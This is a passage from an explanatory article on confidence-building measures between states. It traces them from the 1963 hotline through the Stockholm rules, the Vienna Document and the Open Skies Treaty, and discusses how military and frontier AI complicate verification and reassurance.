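# Confidence-building measures between states on military and frontier AI

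## What confidence-building measures are and what AI changes

A confidence-building measure is a step states take to reduce mistrust and the risk of unintended conflict by sharing information, announcing military activities or opening a channel between governments. Such measures are usually voluntary or politically binding, so a state that breaks them damages its reputation but does not face legal action. The term entered diplomatic language in the 1970s, when the Cold War alliances and the neutral states of Europe agreed to warn each other of large manoeuvres. Researchers and governments have since proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). These proposals cover military AI, which armed forces use for anything from decision support to autonomous weapons. They also cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which private companies usually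 build.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), starts from a standard definition of confidence-building measures as planned procedures that prevent hostilities, avert escalation, reduce military tension and build trust between countries. This definition does not require states to give up weapons or forces. A state that announces an exercise of 20,000 troops, for example, keeps all of them. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reserves the term "arms control" for agreements to forgo developing, fielding or using certain weapons. Verification means checking whether a state keeps to an agreed limit or has declared the truth, so it can serve either an arms control treaty or a simple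 announcement.

The measures fall into four kinds:

- Communication: two leaders keep a direct line open for use in a crisis.
- Notification: a state tells its neighbours some weeks ahead that it will hold a large exercise.
- Data exchange: governments report their military spending to the United Nations on a regular basis.
- Observation or visits: a host state, the one whose territory or unit is on view, invites foreign officers to watch its troops.

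Other writers define confidence-building measures more broadly. CNAS, following the scholar Marie-France Desjardins, also counts "rules of the road" for military operations and limits on readiness. Those limits are close to arms control, and Puscas finds that states have adopted them less often in multilateral settings than transparency or cooperation measures.

### Guessing intentions from preparations

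Tanks moved to a border look much the same in satellite images whether the state that sent them plans to attack or fears being attacked. International relations scholars call the result the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being cheated and gains little by cheating, when both gain much from cooperating and suffer much from failing to, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Cooperation is also more likely when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones.

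Confidence-building measures do not change what weapons states have, so they work mainly by changing what states expect of each other. They may also reduce the harm a state suffers when another cheats, since a few weeks' warning gives it time to prepare.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a government sees a 1% chance that its neighbour's next big troop concentration is the start of an attack. Both states have promised to announce their exercises. A state holding an honest exercise announces it 95% of the time, while an attacker, who wants surprise, announces only 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the risk of attack is then about 0.1% if the concentration is announced and about 15% if it isn't. The announcement is reassuring only because attackers are less likely to make one. If they learn to announce their build-ups as exercises as often as honest states do, an announcement no longer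 helps distinguish an exercise from an attack, which is the case for sending observers.

Montgomery (2006) raises a harder objection. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, which Jervis thinks eases the dilemma, Montgomery thinks reassurance becomes harder. Every state then buys defensive weapons whatever its motives, so buying them reveals little, and only a large concession will reassure others. His cases are the Anglo-German naval race, Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts and Mikhail Gorbachev's arms policies. All involve decisions about forces, which demand far more of a state than a letter announcing an exercise. If he is right, the letter should reassure much less.

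### From the hotline to compulsory inspection

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to start adopting confidence-building measures. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum on a direct communications link, the "hotline", intended to speed up communication and prevent accidental nuclear war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*.

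In Europe, governments had a different fear, which the OSCE, which grew out of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, recalls as the concern that a state could use recurrent large exercises to launch a surprise attack. In August 1975 the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania, 35 in all, signed the conference's *Final Act* (1975) at Helsinki. The signatories said misunderstanding was a danger when states "lack clear and timely information" about each other's military activities. As a modest remedy, a state would announce its largest manoeuvres, giving their purpose, area, dates and troop numbers. It could choose whether to invite observers, how many, and on what conditions.

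The next round of talks opened in Stockholm in January 1984 and stalled for eighteen months over the conference's purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies favoured declarations, while NATO wanted concrete measures. According to the history included in the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a substantive result seemed possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept on-site inspection. This is one party's account, but the agreed text does show how far the terms had changed since 1975.

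| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | 21 days, above 25,000 troops | 42 days, from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Soviet territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | All of it west of the Urals |
| Observers | By voluntary invitation | Compulsory invitation to all participants, from 17,000 troops |
| Forecasts | None | Yearly calendar; no exercise above 40,000 troops unless listed in it |
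| Inspection | None | On request, with no right of refusal |

The bargain in these inspection rules recurs in later proposals. A state that doubted another's compliance named an area and gave its reasons. The receiving state could dispute those reasons but could not delay the visit by doing so. It had to reply within 24 hours and let a team of up to four inspectors enter the country within 36 hours of the request. The team then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground, the air or both, using its own maps, cameras and binoculars and accompanied by escorts from the receiving state. Afterwards, the inspecting state sent its report to every participating state.

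The rules also protected the host state. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. A host could keep inspectors out of military installations, ships, vehicles and aircraft if it kept the closed areas as small as possible and did not use them to hide an exercise. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a division was in the field without learning what was inside its vehicles.

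All this rested on a political commitment that took effect on 1 January 1987, not on a treaty. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the risk of surprise attack that the agreement reduced as "remote but still significant".

Confidence-building measures do not resolve the underlying dispute. India and China had several for their disputed border, but CNAS notes that these did not prevent the fighting in 2020. Both sides mostly avoided using firearms, as their 1996 and 2005 agreements required, and CNAS thinks this probably kept the death toll down. This is plausible, though nobody can know how the two armies would have behaved without the agreements.

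### What could go wrong with military AI

The most obvious worry is that a system will malfunction. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data, and for some military tasks, such as warning of a nuclear attack, there are hardly any real cases to learn from. A system can do well in the laboratory and then fail when conditions change. The security dilemma makes this worse, because a military that expects its rival to field a new system first has a motive to cut its own testing short, and the rival has the same motive. CNAS calls the outcome a "race to the bottom" on safety and distinguishes it from an arms race, since the two sides may spend modestly and still deploy systems that neither has tested properly.

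AI malfunctions matter to other states because they can threaten global security. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 UNIDIR report by Puscas, separates the dangers of the technology (safety failures, cyberattacks on AI systems, and operators who trust a system too much or too little) from the dangers to global security (miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons). Puscas stresses that the first kind contributes to the second, because a system that is not robust malfunctions, which can lead to miscalculation and escalation.

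Inadvertent escalation, in which a confrontation grows more violent although no leader has decided that it should, can happen without a malfunction. An unmanned vessel can follow its programming exactly and cross a boundary that a human captain would have known to avoid. Two autonomous systems can react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. If the radio link is down, a government that wants a ceasefire may be unable to recall its machines. This last problem is older than computers. CNAS cites the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought after their governments had made peace, because the news travelled slowly.

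When an autonomous system fires on a patrol, the government that lost the patrol must decide whether a leader ordered the shot, a local commander chose it, or no human meant it to happen. Human soldiers also exceed their orders, so the ambiguity is not new, but software adds another possible explanation that outsiders find hard to test. With AI, reassurance must therefore give a rival grounds to believe that a state has its own systems under control, as well as that it does not intend to attack.

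Most of this is inference from how the technology works and from older accidents. CNAS published in January 2021, and some of its technical premises are outdated, including the claim that even the most advanced systems cannot understand broad guidance from a commander. A more capable system might make fewer mistakes, but its actions would be no easier for an adversary to attribute. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, add that states cannot be certain how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until they have combat experience with it. They think dialogue could help states learn this faster, but doubt that Cold War measures will succeed unless states adapt them.

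### What AI makes harder to see

The Stockholm rules covered troops, tanks and aircraft sorties, which outsiders can count. The participants also acknowledged that national technical means, a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, could help monitor compliance. A satellite can photograph a drone on a runway or the roof of a data centre, but the images don't show what the software does. CNAS expects relative military strength to become harder to judge as capability shifts into software, but acknowledges that AI tools for intelligence analysis might make armed forces more transparent. Both could happen at once if, for example, tanks became easier to find while their software became harder to assess.

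Outsiders depend on what a state reports about itself when they cannot check for themselves, which is why Puscas calls self-reporting the cornerstone of multilateral work on cyber security. But the worked example above depended on honest and hostile states behaving differently, and a hostile state loses almost nothing by filing a false report that nobody can check.

AI systems can also change faster than states exchange information about them. Under the Stockholm rules, states exchanged their calendars by 15 November for the whole of the following year, which was sensible because raising a division takes months or years. A software update can change what a fleet of drones can do overnight, with no visible change to the drones. An inspection report or a declaration about an AI system describes the version that existed on that day. A slower form of this problem exists in biology, where Puscas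 records the criticism that scientific advances risk outpacing the forms states file under the Biological Weapons Convention.

It is also unclear what a state would declare. The same language model can draft a company's letters and summarise intercepted messages for an intelligence service, and no threshold comparable to 13,000 troops separates the two uses. At a UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, government delegates raised the lack of an agreed definition of AI as an obstacle. The reply, as Puscas summarises it, was that states had agreed on measures for outer space without defining a space weapon. That is a fair precedent up to a point, but a rocket launch is much easier to see than a model's move from commercial to intelligence use.

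Under the Stockholm measures, the host state commanded the troops on display, but companies hold most of the information a rival would want about frontier models: how they were trained, which tests they failed, and what went wrong after release. A government can share only what it gets from these companies, which have trade secrets to guard. Workshop participants saw a need to involve industry but did not settle how. One possible precedent comes from outer space, where commercial operators with investments to protect began to define best practices when talks between governments stalled. Puscas describes these practices as "unofficial" confidence-building measures.

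Because of these features, a worried rival will want test results, incident records and perhaps a visit to the laboratory, as well as a head count. An intelligence service would want the same things. A list of the conditions in which a targeting system fails is good evidence that its owner tests carefully, but it also helps an enemy defeat the system. Stockholm's negotiators could let inspectors into the field and keep them out of the vehicles. With AI, much of what a rival fears is inside the system, where a similar limit would keep inspectors from seeing it. The cases therefore need to show which disclosures reassure a rival and which only help its intelligence services.

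## The Vienna Document: exchanging military data and announcing exercises

The Vienna Document expanded the Stockholm rules. It commits 57 states in Europe, Central Asia and North America to describe their armed forces to each other, announce large exercises and let foreign officers check. The document dates from 1990 and was revised in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. The 2011 text, published by the OSCE, is still current. Like the Stockholm rules, it is a political commitment.

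The Vienna Document covers Europe, including Russia west of the Urals, and the Central Asian member states. Its rules apply to American and Canadian troops in Europe but not at home. It largely excludes warships, an omission Russian officials have long criticized.

### The yearly inventory

By 15 December each state sends all the others a list of its land and air forces in the zone, valid from 1 January. For land forces the list goes down to the brigade or regiment. It gives each unit's place in the chain of command, its peacetime location, its authorised number of personnel and its main equipment, such as tanks, armoured combat vehicles, heavy artillery and helicopters. States also exchange their defence plans and budgets, and can ask each other questions about them.

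A neighbour can use the list as a baseline. If satellites find two brigades at a base where the list has one, a unit has moved, and the list helps the neighbour work out which unit it was and where it came from. The list is much less useful for judging whether a brigade could fight next week, because it gives authorised strength rather than the number of soldiers present, and a state doesn't have to declare its ammunition stocks or war plans. These omissions protect the host, because a rival learns where the barracks are, which it probably already knew, but not how long the garrison could hold out.

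### Announcing exercises and inviting observers

A state must notify all other participating states in writing at least 42 days before a military exercise that reaches any of the thresholds in the middle column below. It must also invite observers if the exercise reaches a somewhat higher level.

| | Notify 42 days ahead | Invite observers |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
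| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of 100 mm and above | 250 | 250 |
| Troops in a parachute, helicopter or amphibious landing | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The notice gives the purpose of the exercise, its dates and area, the level of command, and the numbers of troops and weapons. Other states can then compare what the host announced with what it does. If a state has announced ten days of defensive drills and its brigades are still in the field a month later, its neighbours can ask about a specific discrepancy.

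Each participating state may send two observers to an exercise above the higher threshold. The host sets their programme, briefs them, gives them maps and shows them the troops at work, but doesn't have to take them to restricted sites. The observers can confirm that the exercise is taking place, that it roughly matches the notice, and that what the units are doing is consistent with training, but they can't rule out other activity nearby that they aren't shown.

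States still exchange yearly calendars of exercises, as they did under the Stockholm Document. The Vienna Document's one real arms control measure limits each state to one exercise above 40,000 troops or 900 tanks in any three years.

### Checking without an invitation

A state that suspects a neighbour of holding a large unannounced exercise can ask for an inspection. The procedure, including the host's right to close off sensitive points, has changed little since the Stockholm Document. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year, which is a low limit because 56 other states share it. All three can be used up by spring, months before the large exercises that often take place in September.

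Evaluation visits check the yearly inventory. With about five days' notice, a small team visits a declared unit at its home base, where the commander briefs them and they see the personnel and equipment listed in the inventory. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has declared, up to a maximum of 15. The visitors choose the unit, so the host can't be sure which entries they will check, and a false entry carries some risk of being discovered.

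These visits became routine. States carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012, according to the US Defense Department's inspection-readiness programme. Russia used its rights too, and in April 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, it sent inspectors to the British-led exercise Joint Warrior off Scotland.

The last procedure is for a crisis. A state worried by unusual and unscheduled military activity outside normal peacetime locations can demand an explanation, even if the activity is below every threshold. The other state has 48 hours to reply, and both the question and the reply go to all participants. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting with the other state or with all participants within a further 48 hours. The state being questioned decides how much to explain, and no one can force it to open its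 files or barracks.

### One exercise above the threshold and one below

Two hypothetical exercises both start on 1 September, 60 kilometres from a border, and involve the same two brigades and 140 tanks. The first has 9,300 troops and the second 8,700, a difference of about one battalion.

For the first, the neighbour receives a notice by 21 July. It checks both brigades against the yearly inventory, finds the numbers plausible and knows when the troops should go home. In late August its satellites find trains carrying tanks towards the border, as the notice led it to expect. It isn't entitled to send observers, since 9,300 troops is well short of the 13,000 threshold, but it can save its inspection for something else. If the troops stay past the announced date, it has grounds to ask why.

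The neighbour may receive no notice of the second exercise, though the trains look the same as for the first. The host can legally stay silent, and an honest state and an attacker would both do so, so the neighbour can't infer anything from the silence. It also can't count soldiers by satellite to within 600. If its analysts estimate 9,500, it doesn't know whether the host has broken the rule or the analysts have miscounted. It can request an inspection, if the host's yearly quota isn't already full, or use the crisis procedure, which looks like an accusation.

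States fixed a small part of this problem in 2012. Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12*, a state with no notifiable exercise in a calendar year must give notice of one exercise below the thresholds on its own territory. This keeps small armies in the habit of notifying and tells their neighbours about at least one exercise a year. But states choose which exercise to announce, guided "at their own discretion" by military significance, so a state with something to hide can announce a different exercise.

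### Snap exercises and split exercises

The 42-day rule has an exception for snap exercises, which the troops themselves don't know about in advance. The exception is reasonable because a government can't test whether its army is ready to move at once if it has published the date six weeks earlier. The host sends its notice when the troops start to move, and it must invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours at a size that requires observation.

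On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered a readiness test of some 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. The next morning armed men seized Crimea's parliament. Even if Russia gave notice when the test began, its neighbours could not have had the six weeks of warning that the rule normally provides. Russia held many more snap exercises in the following years, and by 2020 Western forces were also training more often near borders at short notice.

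The other gap is in what counts as one exercise. The thresholds apply to land forces training together under a single operational command, so a state can run several exercises at the same time under separate commands and count each on its own.

The disputes over Zapad ("West"), a large exercise that Russia usually holds with Belarus every four years, were about this kind of counting. For Zapad 2017 the two governments declared about 12,700 troops, just under the threshold for having to invite observers from every participating state. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, put the real number above 100,000, which Russia denied. The two sides may have been counting the same troops differently, with Russia treating other drills that month as separate exercises and von der Leyen treating them all as one. Belarus did invite observers from several neighbouring countries, but they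 could not establish what was happening on Russian territory.

Russia's defence ministry put participation in Zapad 2021 at up to 200,000. Under the Vienna Document, it counted about 6,400 troops in Russia, and the figure for Belarus was 12,800, again slightly below the observation threshold. Together, these counts come to less than a tenth of the 200,000.

A violation is hard to prove. Some of the 200,000 were probably outside the zone or in naval and support units that the rules don't count, and armies sometimes run unrelated drills in the same month. But neighbours had little reason to feel reassured when the number was just under the threshold twice. A notice helps when it is the simplest explanation for what satellites detect, and a notice for 6,400 troops didn't explain the activity Russia itself was publicizing.

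### The failed attempts to update the document

The states had planned to keep closing such gaps. According to the OSCE's *Key documents*, they are to meet at least every five years to reissue the text. The meeting due in 2016 produced no new version, and none has appeared since.

Western proposals from those years would have lowered the notification thresholds, allowed more inspections, strengthened the crisis procedure and let independent missions establish the facts on the ground. In 2019 Germany submitted a package with 33 co-sponsors, including all the other NATO members and Ukraine. Russia "categorically rejected" it, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). In December 2020, 43 states again declared that they wanted an update, but the document can be changed only by consensus.

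Moscow argued that states should carry out the 2011 text as it stood, and later that Europe first needed a broader arms control agreement. Germany's account gives one side of the dispute, and Russia also wanted changes. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, listed what Moscow could seek in a revision: rules for the forces NATO rotates through its eastern members, measures at sea, and inspections of missile-defence sites. Each side wanted to know more about the other's military strengths. The Western package would have revealed more about large Russian land exercises near NATO's borders, while the Russian list covered Western navies and missile defences. The two sides could in theory have traded these measures, but nobody seriously tried to negotiate such a trade after 2014.

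### The questions Russia did not answer

Ukraine had relied on the document since the first weeks of the conflict. In March 2014 it invited unarmed officers from other participating states to visit Crimea, and armed men turned them back at the entrance to the peninsula. By October of that year 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states in five visits in Russia. None of the visitors could enter the parts of Ukraine that Kyiv didn't control, where visits would have been most useful.

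In the spring of 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine and in Crimea. Ukraine used the crisis procedure to ask why, got no satisfactory answer, and called a meeting for 10 April, which Russia did not attend. On 22 April, Russia's defence minister announced that the exercise was over and the troops would return to their bases, but much of their equipment stayed behind.

The second build-up came that autumn. In November and December Russian officers inspected Latvian forces under the Vienna Document. Latvia planned to use the same right to inspect the Bryansk and Smolensk regions on 24–29 January 2022, but Russia refused, citing the pandemic. Covid had interrupted inspections elsewhere, but the Latvian defence ministry pointed out that it had not stopped Russia from holding military exercises.

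Then the requests came quickly:

- On about 10 February Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania asked Belarus for the numbers of troops and weapons in a joint exercise with Russia. Belarus replied that the exercise was below the threshold. NATO's secretary general had said a week earlier that he expected 30,000 Russian troops there.
- On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia for a detailed explanation of its activities near the border and in Crimea. The 48 hours passed without a reply.
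- On 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting of all participants. It took place on 15 February, and Russia's representative did not come.

Russia invaded on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

On 14 February the Ukrainian and Belarusian defence ministers also agreed to visit each other's exercises, which the Ukrainian minister, Oleksii Reznikov, called a positive signal. Ten days later Russian columns crossed the border from Belarus and headed towards Kyiv. We don't know what Belarus's minister knew when he made the offer. Either way, the Ukrainian government wanted reassurance and found some in a measure that had almost no bearing on the invasion.

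### Did the document fail?

On the plainest reading, the Vienna Document failed. States wrote its rules to make a surprise build-up in Europe difficult, but the rules did not slow down a participating state that, with another participant's help, assembled an invasion force on a neighbour's border over several months.

Defenders answer that the document could never have stopped a state that had decided on war, but that it let everyone see Russia refuse to engage. In February 2026 the British ambassador Neil Holland told the OSCE, in *Correcting Russia's false claims about the OSCE*, that participating states had made "full use" of the Vienna Document before the invasion and that Russia had repeatedly refused to engage. Holland was answering Russian accusations and had an interest in describing events that way, but the sequence of requests and missed deadlines supports him.

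The refusal's value as a warning depends on how often states refuse when they are not about to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government puts the chance of invasion at 20% before it sends its question, and that attackers refuse to answer 90% of the time. If other states refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance to about 82%. If they refuse 45% of the time, because they are bluffing or resent the question, a refusal raises it to only about 33%.

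Russia ignored the procedure in April 2021 and did not invade that spring, so anyone who remembered this had a reason to discount its silence in February 2022. Each time a state skips a meeting and nothing happens, its next absence is weaker evidence that it plans to attack. A government that expects to hide preparations later could skip meetings on purpose so that its absence then causes less alarm.

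The main warnings in 2022 also came from outside the Vienna Document. Satellite companies were publishing photographs of the camps, and the American and British governments were saying openly that they expected an attack. Russia's refusal under the Vienna Document added evidence that didn't depend on trusting American intelligence, which some European governments doubted after Iraq. Any delegation in Vienna could see that the question was fair, that the deadline had passed and that Russia had not attended. It is harder to show that this changed any government's preparations. Reznikov's remark on 14 February, a day after Russia missed its deadline, suggests that it didn't always.

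The reply is right about what the document can do, but it claims more for the warning than the record supports. Other states can learn more from a refusal to explain when explanations are routine. Explanations were fairly routine through the 1990s and 2000s, but less so after 2014. By 2022, eight years of snap exercises, evasive counting and missed meetings had already made a refusal harder to interpret.

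### Where it stands in 2026

The Vienna Document remains in use without Russia. The German Federal Foreign Office wrote in December 2025 that the document still applies to all 57 states, but that Russia suspended its participation in January 2022 and ended it permanently that March. The head of Russia's delegation at the Vienna talks wrote to the chair of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE's military body, on 16 January 2023 that Russia would not supply the yearly information on its forces for 2023, according to a news report carried by Mamul.am.

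Compliance is in doubt in other states besides Russia. Germany notes that Armenia and Azerbaijan, which have fought each other, apply the rules only in part. The chapter on the Vienna Document in the US State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) has sections on Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan as well as Russia. Elsewhere, inspections and visits continue in large numbers, some of them under extra bilateral arrangements. This keeps inspectors trained and inventories current, but much of the activity is now between countries that aren't afraid of each other, where reassurance is easy to give and not much needed.

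Russia still takes part in the Forum, however, and on 24 June 2026 the head of its delegation addressed the 1,140th meeting. In that speech, *Об опасном курсе государств НАТО и Евросоюза на милитаризацию Европы*, Zhdanova (2026) accused NATO and EU states of following a dangerous course towards the militarisation of Europe. Such accusations fall short of an exchange of data, but Russia's participation means that a revival would not have to start by setting up a new forum.

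Hardly anyone expects the Vienna Document to be updated while the war in Ukraine lasts. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the war makes an update to cover military AI unlikely any time soon. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, sees a possible opening in a ceasefire, which the OSCE might help to monitor, and in a review of the rules on notifying and observing exercises. Negotiators revising those rules would first have to define what counts as one exercise. Otherwise, lower thresholds would mostly lead states to split their exercises into smaller ones that stay below them.

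## The Open Skies Treaty: agreed flights over a rival's territory

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, twenty years before the Helsinki rules on exercises, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other to fly reconnaissance over their territory. Eisenhower (1955) said in his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* that each side could take all the pictures it chose and study them at home. He hoped this would reduce the fear of surprise attack and make later disarmament easier.

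Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the plan at the buffet after the session. The US ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described the reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would only let both intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had, and would leave armaments as they were. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that he would have paid a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of enemy positions during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. This was their underlying objection, since photographs that show no attack is coming can also help whoever holds them to plan one.

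Khrushchev's suspicion was partly right. According to the article *Open Skies*, the Americans also wanted to reduce the secrecy around the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders thought the United States had more to gain, and they were probably right, since much about American bases was already public. But they did not oppose all inspection. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), Eisenhower told his advisers a week later that Khrushchev had asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan instead. Eisenhower offered to accept it if the Soviets accepted his, but they did not reach an agreement. In 1956 American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union without permission.

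### What had changed by 1992

When President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that photographed each other's bases, so refusing a flight protected far fewer secrets than in 1955. The Soviet Union had also accepted inspections on the ground in 1986. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact started negotiating in February 1990. Both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the time 24 states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

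The treaty entered into force on 1 January 2002. Unlike the Vienna Document, it is legally binding, and it covers all of its members' territory, including Siberia and North America. *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), by the US Congressional Research Service, reports that most analysts in 1992 expected the flights to reveal little that American satellites had not already shown. This made the treaty acceptable to the two largest powers, but it later gave American critics a reason to call the flights redundant.

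### One flight, from notice to take-off

A member state that wants to photograph another's garrisons first needs an unused flight in its yearly quota. The treaty text in Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) set the number of flights a state must accept each year at 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, 12 for countries such as Germany, Britain and Ukraine, and two for Portugal. A state can't make more flights than it has to accept, or use more than half of them on one country. These rules address the fear of a one-sided bargain, because any state that observes others must also accept flights over its own territory, and they limit how often a rival can fly overhead.

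The team then gives the host and all the other members at least 72 hours' notice before it arrives. If it sends the notice at 9 a.m. on Monday, it can land at 9 a.m. on Thursday and hand over its route at noon. The host has until 4 p.m. to accept the route or propose changes. If they haven't agreed by 8 p.m., the team may call off the flight without having it count against its quota. If they agree, the team can take off at noon on Friday and must finish by 9 a.m. the following Monday.

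The notice eases a host's fear of being caught unprepared by giving it four days to halt a sensitive test or cover a prototype. An army massing to invade, with its vehicles, fuel and field hospitals, is much harder to hide in that time. The host also doesn't see the route until the observing team arrives, so it can't hide only what lies along the flight path.

The route may cross any point in the country, including military bases and airspace closed as hazardous. The host can ask for changes because of weather, the state of an airfield or a breach of the treaty's rules, but not to keep a base out of the pictures. During ground inspections, a host can close sensitive points to visitors. Open Skies instead protects such places by limiting how much detail the sensors can record.

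The aircraft must fly straight between the points in its plan, and it may not circle a place or pass over it twice without permission. These limits are meant to stop a crew from lingering over one target. Each starting airfield also has a maximum flight distance, such as 5,000 km for Kubinka, near Moscow, and 1,200 km for each of Germany's two airfields.

### Who checks the aircraft

A host's most obvious fear is that visitors have brought better equipment than they admit. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty* reproduces an annex under which every member may take part when a state certifies a new type of observation aircraft. Experts examine the sensors on the ground and in flight, and the host can inspect the aircraft again before each mission. On the way to and from the starting airfield, the sensors are blocked by covers that can be removed only from outside the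 aircraft. The host checks the covers on arrival and departure.

The treaty also bans equipment for intercepting radio and other electronic signals, which would reveal far more about air defences than a photograph. A host that still distrusts the visitors' aircraft can insist on supplying its own. To prevent the host from supplying a poor camera, the treaty normally requires the host's aircraft to carry every permitted type of sensor at the full permitted capability.

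The host state normally sends two monitors and an interpreter on each flight, plus one more monitor for each sensor station on the aircraft. They can see whether the visiting crew keeps to the route and uses the sensors as agreed. The flights also bring together officers who might otherwise never meet. Two Hamburg researchers quoted in The Moscow Times (2020) counted this contact among the treaty's merits.

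### What a resolution of 30 centimetres shows

Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which an image still shows them as separate. To illustrate this roughly, the last column below gives the number of squares with sides of that length that a tank hull about 7 m long and 3.5 m wide would cover.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | Squares covered by a tank |
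|---|---|---|
| Film and video cameras | 30 cm | About 23 by 12 |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | About 14 by 7 |
| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | About 2 by 1 |

At a resolution of 30 cm, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck, count parked vehicles and notice that a motor pool has emptied. A soldier seen from above covers only one or two 30 cm squares and is easy to miss. The image can't show what is inside a building, whether a missile has a nuclear warhead or how well a crew is trained. The Congressional Research Service notes that the permitted sensors also can't pick up details of electronic equipment.

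The infrared scanner records heat, so it works at night and may show which engines have been running. Radar works at night and through cloud, but it can show two tanks parked side by side as one. The treaty barred infrared for the first few years unless both sides agreed.

Resolution also depends on height. A camera that resolves 30 cm from 2,000 m would resolve about 15 cm from 1,000 m, so certification sets a minimum height for each such sensor. If clouds force the aircraft below that height, the host can have the sensor switched off. These limits address the fear that flights meant to reassure will be used to collect technical intelligence on weapons. Every sensor must also be commercially available to all members, so no state can use a secret camera on the flights.

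### Who gets the pictures

The images stay on board until the flight ends, and the crew may not transmit them. Both sides are present when the film is sealed, and if one side develops it, the other may send two officials to watch. The host can take a complete copy, so it knows exactly what its visitors photographed and would notice if they later published an altered picture.

Every other member can also buy copies of the pictures. Portugal, with two flights a year, can therefore study pictures from an American or German mission and assess a garrison without relying on an ally's summary. Sharing also makes it harder for one government to release only the pictures that suit it.

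The treaty lets members use the images only for the treaty's purposes, which include openness about military activities, monitoring of arms control agreements and crisis prevention. This rule answers Khrushchev's objection, but it is also the weakest, because host monitors can watch the camera but can't check whether copies of the photographs are later used to plan air strikes.

### Flights over Russia, Ukraine and the United States

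The treaty's members made about 1,500 flights between 2002 and October 2019. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to State Department figures that the Congressional Research Service cites.

A state can also invite flights outside the quotas. Ukraine did so in 2014, and the flights helped monitor activity along its border with Russia. In December 2018, after Russia had seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, the United States flew another special mission over Ukraine with allied officers on board. Such flights gave governments pictures they could discuss openly without revealing what their own satellites could see. They also signalled support for Ukraine, a different purpose from reassuring Russia.

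The treaty's record is stronger evidence that its procedures worked than that they reassured anyone. Hundreds of crews flew over former enemies, and experts at the treaty's consultative commission in Vienna settled most disputes. It is much harder to find a case in which a government believed an attack was likely, saw the aerial photographs and changed its mind.

### The restrictions over Kaliningrad and near Georgia

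Two Russian restrictions caused most of the trouble. Davis traces both in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to a total of 500 km. It said a long Polish flight that year had endangered civil aviation. A 500 km route can still cross Kaliningrad twice, since the territory is only about 200 km across, but other members said the limit broke the treaty and left parts of an important military area uncovered. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 km there. It may have done so to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

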